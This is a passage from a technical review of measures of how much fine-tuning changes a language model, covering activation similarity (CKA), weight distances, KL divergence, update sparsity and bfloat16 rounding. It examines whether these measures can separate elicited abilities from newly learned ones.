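Comparisons between base and fine-tuned language models go back to BERT. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, finding the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, and dependency parsing (identifying the grammatical links between words in a sentence). For each model, they built a table of how similarly it represents every pair of inputs, much as CKA does, then correlated the base model's table with the fine-tuned model's. On ordinary Wikipedia text, fine-tuning on the first two tasks mainly changed the top few of BERT's 12 layers, while fine-tuning on parsing changed the model from about layer 5 upward.

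This weakens the case for treating a large change as a sign of new learning. Merchant and colleagues included parsing as a contrast because earlier research suggested that BERT already contained much of the information a parser needs. So the deepest change came with an ability that was probably already latent in BERT. However, the parser trained for 20 passes through its data, while BERT is usually fine-tuned for only a few, so some of the depth may come from the longer training.

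They also noticed that fine-tuning changed BERT's activations a lot on sentences like the training examples and much less on other sentences.

### Why later layers change most

*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) tested whether the pattern holds beyond BERT, using 15 models with up to 6.9 billion weights, including two that aren't Transformers. For each run, Billa measured the distance between the activations before and after fine-tuning at seven depths, on 290 inputs, and fitted a straight line through the seven distances. The line sloped upward in 189 of the 190 runs that used ordinary training methods, so change grew toward the output.

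Later layers might change more whatever the model is learning, because they sit closer to the point where training measures the error and tend to receive larger updates. To check this, Billa rescaled the updates after every training step so that each layer's weights moved by the same fraction, one thousandth, in the direction they would have moved anyway. This stops later layers from receiving proportionally larger updates, though it doesn't equalise the size of the gradients themselves.

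Whether the slope survived depended on the model. Some Transformers apply attention and then a feed-forward step, while others run the two in parallel and add the results. Among small models (up to 350 million weights), the slope survived in 10 of 12 tests on sequential models but only 2 of 8 on parallel ones. The 2 of 8 figure is a little uncertain, because Billa counts one tiny positive slope, 0.018 for Pythia, as a collapse here but as a survival in another tally.

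Billa tested one model of each design at 1.3 to 1.4 billion weights, and the slope persisted in both. The side-by-side model now had the steeper slope (0.265 against 0.099), so the gap between the designs reversed, although Billa describes it as narrowing with scale.

The control also introduces a distortion, because some training objectives send almost no gradient to the early layers, and rescaling amplifies that small gradient into updates that are mostly noise. When the slope flattens under such an objective, the cause may just be a lot of random change in the early layers.

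Update size therefore seems to explain part of the pattern, though how much varies from model to model. Regardless of how much it explains, the slope couldn't separate elicitation from new learning. It appeared even when models continued with their pretraining objective, predicting the next token, on Wikipedia text. It was usually steeper when the new objective differed more from the old one, but a model can use old knowledge for a new kind of task.

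In Billa's results, the amount of CKA change also depends heavily on the layer. The final layer accounted for 41% of the total change across all seven depths in BERT-base, 47% in the small Pythia model, 98% in GPT-2 and practically all of it in OPT-125M. Measurements of OPT-125M that stopped at 90% of its depth would have shown almost no effect from fine-tuning.

### A similarity of 0.99 after 700 billion tokens

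In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used CKA to detect whether somebody had built a model by quietly fine-tuning someone else's. They ran Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, and a range of other models on 200 examples from TruthfulQA, a collection of English questions about popular misconceptions. CKA averaged 0.993 between corresponding layers of Llama 2 and models derived from it, and 0.236 between Llama 2 and unrelated models.

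A detector like this has to work even after extensive fine-tuning, so Zhang and colleagues looked for the most heavily fine-tuned descendants of Llama 2. The table gives each model's CKA with Llama 2 at layer 18.

| Model | Subject of the fine-tuning | Tokens | CKA with Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance | Finance | 5 million | 0.9950 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Conversation | 370 million | 0.9985 |
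| WizardMath | Mathematics | 1.8 billion | 0.9979 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | Chinese | 13 billion | 0.9974 |
| Code Llama | Programming | 500 billion | 0.9947 |
| Llemma | Mathematics | 700 billion | 0.9962 |

Llemma's further training was about a third as long as Llama 2's pretraining, yet its activation similarity score is slightly higher than that of the finance model, which was fine-tuned on 140,000 times less text. The scores show no trend with the amount of training.

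The table doesn't show how much each model gained, but it would be very surprising if 500 billion tokens had taught Llama 2 nothing new about programming. Chinese-LLaMA-2 has tokens in its vocabulary that Llama 2 lacked. These models almost certainly learned a lot and still score above 0.99, so a score that high is hardly any evidence that an ability was already in the base model.

The probe set probably explains much of this. Answering English questions about misconceptions requires no Chinese or programming, so the scores mainly show that the fine-tuned models still represent such questions the way Llama 2 did. A probe set of Chinese sentences or computer programs might well have given very different figures. CKA is biased upward when there are few inputs, but that is a less likely explanation, since the same calculation gave only 0.236 for unrelated models.

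Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the fine-tuned models even represent information along the same directions in activation space as Llama 2. They trained a classifier on Llama 2's activations to tell true answers from false ones, then applied it unchanged to other models' activations. It was right about 80% of the time on fine-tuned versions such as Chinese-LLaMA-2, but about half the time, no better than guessing, on unrelated models such as Mistral.

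Zhang and colleagues also found that they could still use CKA to identify Llama 2 as the source after removing up to 90% of its weights without retraining, although the heavily pruned models had become very bad at predicting text. So a high CKA score doesn't even guarantee that a model has kept its old abilities.

They also compared the weights directly. The cosine similarity between all of Llama 2's weights and all of the fine-tuned model's was 0.998 for the finance model, but 0.025 for WizardMath and 0.010 for Llemma. WizardMath's near-zero cosine may come from a misalignment between the two lists of weights rather than any real change, because its score on a second measure, which uses weights from only the last two layers, was 0.9994. Llemma's second score was only 0.226, so its weights more likely did change substantially.

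### Unrelated models can be just as similar

Tang and colleagues repeated the REEF test on the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven newer models, at layer 18 with 200 examples from TruthfulQA. After debiasing, a base model and its instruction-tuned version scored 0.801 on average, compared with 0.646 for unrelated pairs.

The similarity scores of related and unrelated pairs overlap. For example, Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 0.674 with its own instruction-tuned version and 0.685 with Qwen2.5-7B-Base. Tang and colleagues count the second pair as unrelated because neither model started from the other's weights, but both come from Alibaba and may well share much of their training data.

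The average for unrelated models is also far above the 0.236 that Zhang and colleagues reported, and the reason isn't obvious. Debiasing doesn't explain the gap, because it lowered the average from 0.718. The choice of layer doesn't explain it either, since Zhang and colleagues got 0.222 at layer 18 alone. Both teams took the same number of examples from the same collection.

The studies clearly differed in which models they compared. Zhang and colleagues mostly compared other models with Llama 2, whereas Tang and colleagues compared newer models with one another. Perhaps newer models resemble each other more because their developers train them on more similar data.

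Another possibility is that a few extreme activations dominate the scores that involve Llama 2. Davari and colleagues showed that a single outlier can push CKA to almost zero. Llama 2's descendants would inherit its outliers and score close to 1 against it, while models without them would score very low. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern. This explanation is only a guess, and they also report low similarity between two generations of the InternLM model, a pair that doesn't include Llama 2. Recomputing the scores without the most extreme inputs and directions would be a simple test of it.

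Comparisons across the two papers are shaky until somebody explains the gap. Computed without debiasing, as in REEF, similarity between base models and their instruction-tuned versions averaged 0.843 in tests by Tang and colleagues, compared with 0.996 between Llama 2 and Llemma. At face value, instruction tuning changed the newer models far more than training on 700 billion tokens changed Llama 2, but few people would infer that instruction tuning taught more.

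### Which tokens and which layer

CKA between the same two models can be high or low depending on where it is measured. In *One Model to Translate Them All?*, Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026) used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the base model and fine-tuned it to translate between English and four Indian languages. They trained a separate copy for each language and direction, on about 5 to 10 million sentence pairs each.

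Gain and colleagues measured the copies' improvement with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many word sequences it shares with a reference translation. BLEU rose from 0.6 to 15.6 for English to Telugu and from 5.7 to 31.8 for Telugu to English.

They computed CKA separately for the source sentence and the translation, averaging the activations over the tokens of each. These are the scores between the base model and the two Telugu models in the last three layers:

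| Direction | Tokens compared | Layer 34 | Layer 35 | Layer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Telugu | English source | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| English to Telugu | Telugu translation | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Telugu to English | Telugu source | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Telugu to English | English translation | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

In the first 12 layers, CKA between the base model and the models fine-tuned to translate out of English averages about 0.99. Over layers 28 to 36, it averages 0.64 on the translations, but that average obscures a sharp drop at the end. On the Telugu translation, similarity falls from 0.85 to 0.15 within a single layer. Depending on the layers measured, a researcher could truthfully report that fine-tuning for Telugu left the model nearly unchanged, changed it moderately or changed it drastically.

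These scores don't show whether the model already knew Telugu. The last layer's activations determine the next token, so they have to change when a model starts writing proper Telugu, whether it has just learned the language or could have written it all along. The size of the change doesn't follow the size of the improvement either. BLEU rose by 26 points from Telugu to English and by 15 in the other direction, yet the last layer changed far less on the translations into English. BLEU scores in different languages aren't strictly comparable, but this difference is large.

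Gain and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned models with one another. At layer 36, similarity between the models that translate out of English was above 0.95 on the English source. On the translation, average similarity was about 0.25 for Hindi and Bengali, 0.12 for Tamil and 0.10 for Telugu.

The agreement on English is expected, since the models are copies of one model and all learned to translate from English. The test on the translation feeds a Bengali sentence to models that now write only Hindi, Tamil or Telugu. The Hindi model had become worse at Bengali than the base model, with a BLEU score of 0.3 compared with 1.8. The low similarity between these models therefore reflects lost abilities as well as gained ones.

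### Neurons that switch on as before

Despite the low CKA scores, the translation models used nearly the same neurons. Gain and colleagues compared how often each feed-forward neuron was active in the different fine-tuned models. In the middle and upper layers, the cosine similarity between these frequencies was typically above 0.98, even on the translations. Evidently, two models can differ greatly in the geometry of their activations even when each neuron is active about equally often in both.

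This is a problem for *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025), in which Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning on medicine essentially preserves a model's pretrained representations. They ran models from three families on medical articles, recorded which feed-forward neurons were on or off, and, rather than use CKA, counted how many edits would turn the base model's pattern into the fine-tuned model's. Every layer needed few edits. The weights of the two models also had a high cosine similarity.

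An on/off pattern doesn't record how strongly each neuron fires, so it can miss the kind of change that CKA detected in the translation models. The medical models had also improved very little. Average accuracy on ten medical tests rose from 69.5% to 72.4% for Llama 3, from 75.2% to 80.2% for Qwen2.5 and from 78.9% to 79.3% for Phi-3.5. On questions from medical licensing exams, the medical version of Llama 3 scored 60.6%, below the 65.8% of the general instruction-tuned version. The representations of a model that learns so little may well stay the same, but we can't infer from this that the same holds for models that learn a lot.

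Tanwar and colleagues measured how much of the fine-tuning update lies along the main directions of the base model's weight matrices. In the two medical models they examined, the share was at least 0.75 for the attention matrices, but between 0.20 and 0.28 for two of the three feed-forward matrices. They take this to mean that new knowledge enters the model mainly through those two matrices.

The shape of the matrices could explain much of the difference. The two feed-forward matrices with low shares have several times as many outputs as inputs, so the base model's directions can't span the output space, and even a random update would fall mostly outside them. The third feed-forward matrix has the opposite shape, and its share was about 0.98. Distinguishing new knowledge from an effect of shape would require comparing these shares with those of random updates of the same size.

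### More change, but no better transfer

In *Every Part Has Its Role*, Iyer and Shani (2026) found that the models that changed most from their base did not do best on new tasks, so a larger change did not mean more useful learning. They continued training Llama-3-8B on sentences in which they had replaced some words with synonyms or more general terms. For some models they replaced only nouns, only verbs or only adjectives, and for others they replaced all three. They then fine-tuned every model on seven classification tasks, such as recognising spam and logical fallacies.

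Replacing verbs helped most in six of eight settings, but the models trained this way differed least from the base model, with an average CKA of 0.810 at the final layer. The models trained with all three kinds of replacement differed most, with a CKA of 0.743, and were not consistently better than the rest. The CKA figures cover only the models trained with more general terms. Among those, replacing verbs worked best on three of the four text collections.

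Iyer and Shani included a control that most such studies lack. They trained a matching set of models on the same sentences without replacements, repeating sentences to keep the amount of text equal. These models averaged a CKA of 0.796 with the base model. The models trained with replacements averaged 0.786 or 0.773, depending on how Iyer and Shani chose the new words.

So at least about 90% of the drop from 1 also occurred without the replacements, which were the purpose of the training. The controls also reproduced much of the gap between the verb models and the models with all three kinds, at 0.805 against 0.760. Without the controls, it would have been easy to attribute the entire change to the new words.

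Models that moved further from the base tended to fit their training text better but predict other text worse. Both correlations were modest, at a little under 0.4. Some of the change may therefore be specialisation to the training text.

Each of these training runs took about 13 minutes on five graphics processors, and the average CKA with the base model afterward, including controls, was 0.785 at the final layer. Between Llama 2 and Llemma, which had 700 billion more tokens of training, CKA was 0.996 at layer 18. The two comparisons also used different models and inputs. If we ignored these differences and took a lower CKA to mean more learning, we would conclude that models learned far more from 13 minutes of training, in some cases on nothing but repeated sentences, than from an extra third of a pretraining run.

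## Distance between base and fine-tuned weights

Most weight measures need no probe set, so they avoid some of the choices that made the CKA results hard to interpret. The difficulty is deciding how to reduce the update $\Delta W$, which may contain billions of numbers, to a single figure.

### Measures of an update

The L1 distance adds up the absolute changes. The L2 distance, which for a matrix is also called the Frobenius norm, squares them first:

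$$\|\Delta W\|_1=\sum_{i,j}|\Delta W_{ij}|,\qquad \|\Delta W\|_F=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\Delta W_{ij}^2}$$

A change of 0.01 in one weight adds as much to the L1 distance as changes of 0.0001 in a hundred weights, but ten times as much to the L2 distance. Both distances grow with the number of weights, so researchers often divide the L2 distance by the L2 norm of the base weights to get the relative weight distance, $\|\Delta W\|_F/\|W_{\text{base}}\|_F$. They can also treat each set of weights as one long vector and measure the angle between the two, which stays the same if all the weights in a set grow or shrink by the same factor.

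The spectral norm is the most that the update can stretch any input vector of length 1:

$$\|\Delta W\|_2=\max_{\|v\|=1}\|\Delta W\,v\|$$

If fine-tuning changes every weight in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by 0.0001, the L2 distance is 0.41 whatever the signs of the changes. If all the changes are positive, they reinforce one another along one direction and the spectral norm is also 0.41. If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel and the spectral norm is only about 0.013. The L1 and L2 distances are the same in both cases, but the largest possible effect on the layer's output differs by a factor of about 32.

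These measures all ignore what a weight does in the network. Fisher-weighted distance multiplies each squared change by an estimate of how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to that weight:

$$d_F=\sqrt{\sum_i F_i\,(\Delta\theta_i)^2},\qquad F_i=\mathbb E_{x}\,\mathbb E_{y\sim p_0(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_0(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a single weight and $p_0$ is the base model's output distribution. A weight that can change without affecting the outputs has an $F_i$ near zero and adds almost nothing to the distance. The average runs over inputs $x$, so this measure needs a probe set. For very small updates, $d_F^2/2$ approximates the KL divergence between the two models' outputs, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The approximation ignores interactions between weights.

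The ranking of weight changes by size can depend on the distance measure. In *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020) compared BERT's weights before and after fine-tuning and found that later layers moved further than earlier ones by L1 distance but less by angle.

Researchers fine-tuned BERT on eight language-understanding tasks and compared its attention matrices before and after. Their main finding was that fine-tuned models stay close to their base. On a scale where 0.5 is a right angle, the angle between base and fine-tuned weights was between 0.001 and 0.027. The angle was 0.5 between two random sets of weights, and also between BERT and a random set. An angle of 0.027 implies a relative distance of at least 8.5%, which is small but not negligible.

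### The training recipe largely sets the distance

In Radiya-Dixit and Wang's experiments, the distance between BERT's base and fine-tuned weights was smallest for a task called RTE and largest for one called MNLI. In both tasks, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The most obvious difference is that BERT trained for 234 steps on RTE and 36,816 on MNLI. Across all eight tasks, distance grew roughly with the square root of the number of steps. BERT may also have learned more from MNLI's larger dataset, but the distance would probably have grown with the steps anyway because of how the usual training algorithm works.

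That algorithm is Adam. For each weight, it keeps a running average $\hat m$ of recent gradients (the direction and steepness of the error) and a running average $\hat v$ of their squares, then takes the step

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient stays the same from step to step, the fraction is 1 or −1, and the weight moves by almost exactly the learning rate. This holds whether the gradient is large or small, because its size cancels. A sudden gradient after a long quiet spell can produce a step about three times as large with the usual settings, but the learning rate is a good guide to the size of a step.

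Multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps therefore gives a rough ceiling on how far a weight can move. At a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$ for 400 steps, the ceiling is 0.0012, or 6% of a weight of size 0.02. At $2\times10^{-5}$ for 2,000 steps, it is 0.04, twice the size of that weight. Both are plausible settings for fine-tuning, and their ceilings differ by a factor of 33 regardless of the training data.

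Actual travel is much shorter, because different batches of examples push the same weight in different directions. If the direction were random at every step, the distance would grow with the square root of the number of steps:

| Learning rate | Steps | Travel if every step agrees | Travel if steps are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | 400 | 0.0012 (6% of 0.02) | 0.00006 (0.3%) |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 2,000 | 0.04 (200%) | 0.0009 (4.5%) |

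We can compare this with Radiya-Dixit and Wang's results, though their L1 figures need some interpretation. They report a distance of about 20 between two random 768 × 768 matrices, while summing over all entries would give around 14,000. The largest sum over any single column would be almost exactly 20, so they probably computed that. If so, the weights in the column that changed most moved by about 0.0043 on average for MNLI and 0.00013 for RTE. At their learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, the most a weight could move is 0.74 for MNLI and 0.0047 for RTE, while random steps would move it 0.0038 and 0.0003. BERT's weights evidently moved about as far as they would have in a random walk, and far less than the maximum.

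Learning-rate schedules further limit how far the weights can move. Most recipes raise the learning rate briefly at the start and then lower it gradually. If the rate falls to zero along a straight line or a cosine curve, it averages about half its peak, which roughly halves the maximum distance.

Weight decay, which many recipes add, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. With a decay setting of 0.1, a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ and 2,000 steps, each weight shrinks by about 0.4%. That is small next to the 4.5% from random steps, but it is all in one direction and is unrelated to the task. Weight decay pulls weights towards zero rather than towards their base values, so it doesn't necessarily keep a model close to its base.

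In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) wanted to fine-tune several versions of a small model, pretrained for different lengths of time, and change each by a similar amount. They could do this by using the same learning rate for each, because in their model with 30 million weights, L2 distance was roughly proportional to the learning rate and didn't depend on the length of pretraining.

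When Springer and colleagues added the same amount of random noise to the weights of model versions pretrained for different lengths of time, the versions with longer pretraining lost more of their ability to predict ordinary text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also harmed this ability more in those versions. A relative distance of 1% may therefore be harmless in one base model and damaging in another.

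Model size also complicates comparisons. *SPDF* (2023) reported that a larger GPT model stayed closer to its base than a smaller one when both learned to turn structured data into text. It attributed this to the larger model having better representations and so needing to move less. This is close to the inference that a small change means the ability was already there, and it holds only if the two models were trained with comparable settings. Developers often use lower learning rates for larger models. For example, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, used $10^{-4}$ for models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights and $5\times10^{-6}$ for models with 7 to 8 billion. Over the same number of steps, this difference alone could let the smaller models move 20 times as far. Wide networks can also fit new data with less movement per weight.

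Distance could still be informative when the learning rate, schedule and number of steps are fixed, because a weight then moves further if its gradients point in similar directions. But similar gradients don't distinguish elicitation from new learning. If every training example requires the same change of format, the gradients will be very similar even though the model learns hardly anything. Training on a thousand unrelated facts may teach the model more but leave the weights closer to where they started, because the gradients point in different directions.

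The training recipe also affects how much a model learns, so researchers can't always choose one that keeps the distance small. When Chen and colleagues lowered the learning rate for supervised fine-tuning from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$, the model lost less performance on other tasks but did not perform as well on the new task, even with more passes through the data.

The same base model can solve the same task at very different distances from its original weights. In another experiment, Radiya-Dixit and Wang trained a small output layer but otherwise changed BERT only by learning which weights to set to zero. Zeroing 1.3% of the weights was enough for BERT to recognise paraphrases about as well as after ordinary fine-tuning (91.3 compared with 90.7). They found good solutions with anywhere from about 1% to 40% of the weights removed, many of them far from the base by L1 distance. When they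 shuffled the pretrained weights first, the score fell to 81.2, which is what a model gets by calling every pair a paraphrase. Shuffling keeps the same values and changes only their positions, so the method depends on what BERT learned in pretraining, which is much better evidence for elicitation than any of the distances.

### Predicting what a model forgets

Even if the recipe largely sets the distance, the distance might still predict something about behaviour. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal tested this in *RL's Razor* by comparing how well many measures of change predict forgetting. They wanted to know why RL makes models forget less than supervised fine-tuning does.

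The experiment took hundreds of training runs, so the researchers used a very small, three-layer network. They first trained it on 500 pictures of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. It had to name each item of clothing, but for a digit it could give any number that was correctly odd or even, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all right answers for a picture of a 4. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

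Some runs used RL, which rewarded any answer of the right kind. Others used supervised labels that followed an arbitrary convention, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Shenfeld and colleagues used 15 learning rates and two schedules and saved checkpoints during training, which gave them about 500 results per method. For each measure, they fitted a quadratic curve that predicted forgetting from the amount of change. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

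| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Outputs: forward KL | 0.96 |
| Outputs: reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Outputs: total variation | 0.80 |
| Outputs: L2 distance | 0.56 |
| Weights: Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weights: spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weights: L1 | 0.34 |
| Activations: L2 distance | 0.55 |
| Activations: L1 distance | 0.52 |

The best predictor, forward KL, is

$$\mathbb E_{x}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

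where $\pi_0$ is the base model, $\pi$ is the fine-tuned model and $x$ comes from the new task. It is large when the fine-tuned model has nearly abandoned answers that the base model often gave. Remarkably, it predicted how much the network forgot about clothing from its answers about digits alone.

The weight measures did much worse. Large changes sometimes caused no forgetting, and small changes sometimes caused a lot. Shenfeld and colleagues also tried Fisher weighting, computed on inputs from the old task. It helped, but less than one might expect, possibly because the approximation behind it holds only for small updates, and their highest learning rate, $10^{-3}$, probably produced large ones.

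These results don't show that forward KL can detect new learning. The experiment measured forgetting, and it couldn't have measured novelty because the network had already trained on the odd-or-even task before fine-tuning. Forward KL can also be high when a model has learned nothing of substance. Suppose the base network sees a 4 and spreads its answers evenly over the five even digits. RL accepts all five, so the network can keep the same probabilities, and the KL is 0. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains it to answer 0 every time. If it then gives the answer 0 a probability of 99% and splits the rest evenly among the other four, the KL is about 3.2. Both fine-tuned networks correctly classify the 4 as even and differ only in a convention about how to answer.

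Forward KL was a weaker predictor of forgetting in language models. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and got an $R^2$ of 0.71. The table's figures for weights and activations come only from the small network, so we don't know how well those measures would predict forgetting in a language model.

Chen and colleagues found an even weaker relationship. They trained a small Llama model and a small Qwen model on three tasks: following instructions, general knowledge, and an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. They used RL and two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, one on answers from a larger model and one on the model's own correct answers. Across all 18 combinations of model, task, and method, the correlation between forward KL and the average loss on other tasks was 0.52. This corresponds to an $R^2$ of 0.27, though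 for a straight line instead of a curve.

RL produced less KL and less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning on the same task, as *RL's Razor* predicts, but the relationship did not hold across tasks. After RL on Countdown, the Llama model had a KL of 70.6 and improved slightly on other tasks. After supervised fine-tuning on instruction following, it had a lower KL, 61.1, but lost 26 percentage points. Supervised training on Countdown gave KLs of roughly 800 to 1,250, far above those on the other two tasks, without correspondingly greater forgetting. Pooling tasks with such different scales probably accounts for much of the low correlation. The different scales also mean that a given KL, such as 60, has no fixed meaning even as a measure of forgetting.

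### Similar accuracy, different updates

The training method can also affect the structure of the fine-tuned weights, even when models reach similar accuracy. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) shows this by comparing the two methods on the same tasks.

They used the singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into simple parts:

$$W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

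Each part responds to one input direction $v_i$ and produces output along one direction $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. Shuttleworth and colleagues took the ten strongest parts of each fine-tuned matrix and compared their output directions with those of all the parts of the base matrix. They called an output direction with no similar match an intruder dimension.

They fine-tuned RoBERTa on six classification tasks. On MNLI, full fine-tuning reached 87.5% accuracy and the LoRA versions reached between 86.8% and 87.4%. The LoRA models with ranks up to 16 consistently had intruder dimensions, while the fully fine-tuned models almost never did. Llama-2-7B models trained on mathematics or code followed the same pattern, with intruder dimensions at LoRA ranks up to at least 256. A LoRA model of rank 2,048 trained on mathematics had none and looked much like a fully fine-tuned one.

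Intruder dimensions are strong directions in the fine-tuned weights that match nothing in the base model. Their presence is better evidence of the fine-tuning method than of what the model learned, because full fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the same data without any. When Shuttleworth and colleagues raised the learning rate for a LoRA model on MNLI, the number of intruder dimensions increased while final accuracy stayed about the same.

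The number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting, the loss of RoBERTa's original language ability, but no statistically significant correlation with accuracy on the new task. To test whether the intruders caused the forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest one in each matrix. In a rank-256 Llama model trained on mathematics, reducing it to 30% of its strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by only 0.1%.

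They conclude that the strength of these directions isn't essential to the new task. Their results at lower ranks are less clear. The same cut in a rank-16 mathematics model lowered accuracy by 15%, so some of that model's gain apparently depended on its intruders. This doesn't show whether the gain was new learning or elicitation.

An intruder dimension need not contain any information. Shuttleworth and colleagues point out that adding a strong enough random direction to the base matrix should also produce one.

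## The share of weights that change, and where

Distances add up how far the weights moved. Update sparsity is the share of weights that didn't move at all:

$$\text{sparsity}=1-\frac{\#\{i:\theta_i^{\text{ft}}\neq\theta_i^{\text{base}}\}}{n}$$

where $n$ is the total number of weights and each $\theta_i$ is a weight's stored value.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared the weights of published models before and after each stage of training to measure how many changed. They use "RL" broadly, to include preference training on fixed pairs of better and worse answers. In their main results, RL left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning of three models left 6% to 15% unchanged. Their appendix also lists a preference-trained model at 53.2%, which is still far above the supervised figures.

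A similar share of weights changed in nearly every matrix, but the layer-normalisation weights, which rescale the activations, almost never changed. Different runs also tended to change the same weights. Two runs that differed only in their random seed each changed about 37% of the weights, and about 60% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with the 37% expected by chance.

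### Training only the weights that changed

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether the unchanged weights mattered by running each of two training recipes twice. In the first run, every weight could change. The second run started from the same base model and used the same data and settings, but froze every weight the first run had left unchanged. The restricted models did at least as well. One scored 72.2% on maths problems, against 69.8% for the unrestricted version, and the other averaged 41.9% on five tests, against 40.3%.

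The two runs also ended at similar weights, with 90.5% matching in the maths model and 94.0% in the other. These figures include the frozen weights, which match automatically. If the maths run froze about 77% of the weights, which is the sparsity of the published model trained with that method, then only about 59% of the unfrozen weights ended up at the same value.

Mukherjee and colleagues add that all the weights matched when they allowed differences up to $10^{-4}$, ten times their usual tolerance. But the peak learning rate was $5\times10^{-7}$, so a weight would need about 200 steps in one direction to move that far, or around 40,000 steps in random directions. At that tolerance, the fine-tuned model might also be nearly identical to its base.

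The experiment shows that fine-tuning can reach the same accuracy with some weights frozen, but training a different subset of the weights might also reach it.

### A sparse update can still be large

DeepSeek trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero by RL directly from a pretrained model. After more than 8,000 steps, 86% of its weights were unchanged. But the model has 671 billion weights, so the other 14% come to about 94 billion, over ten times as many as Llama-2-7B has.

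In a model with 7 billion weights, the choice of which 10% change could in principle encode about 3.3 billion bits, or 400 megabytes, even without counting the weights' new values. No training method comes close to using weights that efficiently. Still, the argument that the change has too little room to store new learning is weak here, though it is persuasive for the 26 bytes that Morris and colleagues trained.

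A sparse update can also have full rank, as Mukherjee and colleagues found. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same amount to each of the 4,096 weights on the diagonal of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. This update leaves 99.98% of the weights unchanged but has full rank, because it acts on every input direction. A LoRA update of rank 1 acts on only one direction but generally changes every weight in the matrix. Which of the two updates is smaller therefore depends on whether size is measured by the share of weights changed or by rank.

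### Rounding hides small changes

Most open models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. The seven fraction bits allow 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the weight. A weight's stored value changes only when the weight has moved more than half a gap.

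| Size of weight | Gap between stored values | Steps of $3\times10^{-6}$ in one direction to cross half the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0000005 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.000008 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | about 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | about 650 |

During training, the optimizer usually keeps a second copy of the weights in 32 bits, where small steps can add up. But the model computes with the 16-bit copy, which is usually the one developers publish. Layer-normalisation weights tend to be much larger than the weights in the matrices, which may be why they hardly ever change (see the last row of the table).

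Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured the share of weights that change in each training step. They wanted to reduce the data sent between the computers that train a model and those that generate its answers when the two are far apart. Sending only the changed weights shrinks each update for a 7-billion-weight model from 14 gigabytes to about 108 megabytes.

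Researchers used RL to train five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on maths problems, at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, so the optimizer computed non-zero updates for nearly all of them. Yet about 99% of the weights kept the same bfloat16 value.

The sizes of the weights account for most of this. A change generally has to exceed about 1/256 of a weight to show up in bfloat16, and a typical Adam step is about as large as the learning rate $\eta$. A single step is therefore usually invisible if

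$$|w|>256\,\eta$$

At their learning rate, this threshold is 0.00077. Between 94.8% and 97.6% of the weights in the five models were above it.

These per-step figures aren't comparable with figures for a whole run. If a random 1% of weights changed at every step, only about 2% would remain untouched after 400 steps. In practice, the changes are concentrated in some of the weights. After eight steps, more than 98% still had their original value, compared with the 92% expected from random selection. Small weights probably change repeatedly while large ones stay the same.

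Rounding could also produce much of the difference between RL and supervised fine-tuning over a whole run. Take a weight of 0.02. A plausible recipe for RL is 400 steps at $3\times10^{-6}$, which gives the random travel of 0.00006 calculated earlier. That is about half a gap, so the stored value will be unchanged about 69% of the time. A plausible recipe for supervised fine-tuning is 2,000 steps at $2\times10^{-5}$, which gives 0.0009. That is seven gaps, so the stored value will be unchanged only about 5% of the time. Real weights vary in size and don't move quite at random, but these figures are close to what researchers find in actual models. The calculation doesn't depend on what either model learned.

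### A tolerance that is too loose for small weights

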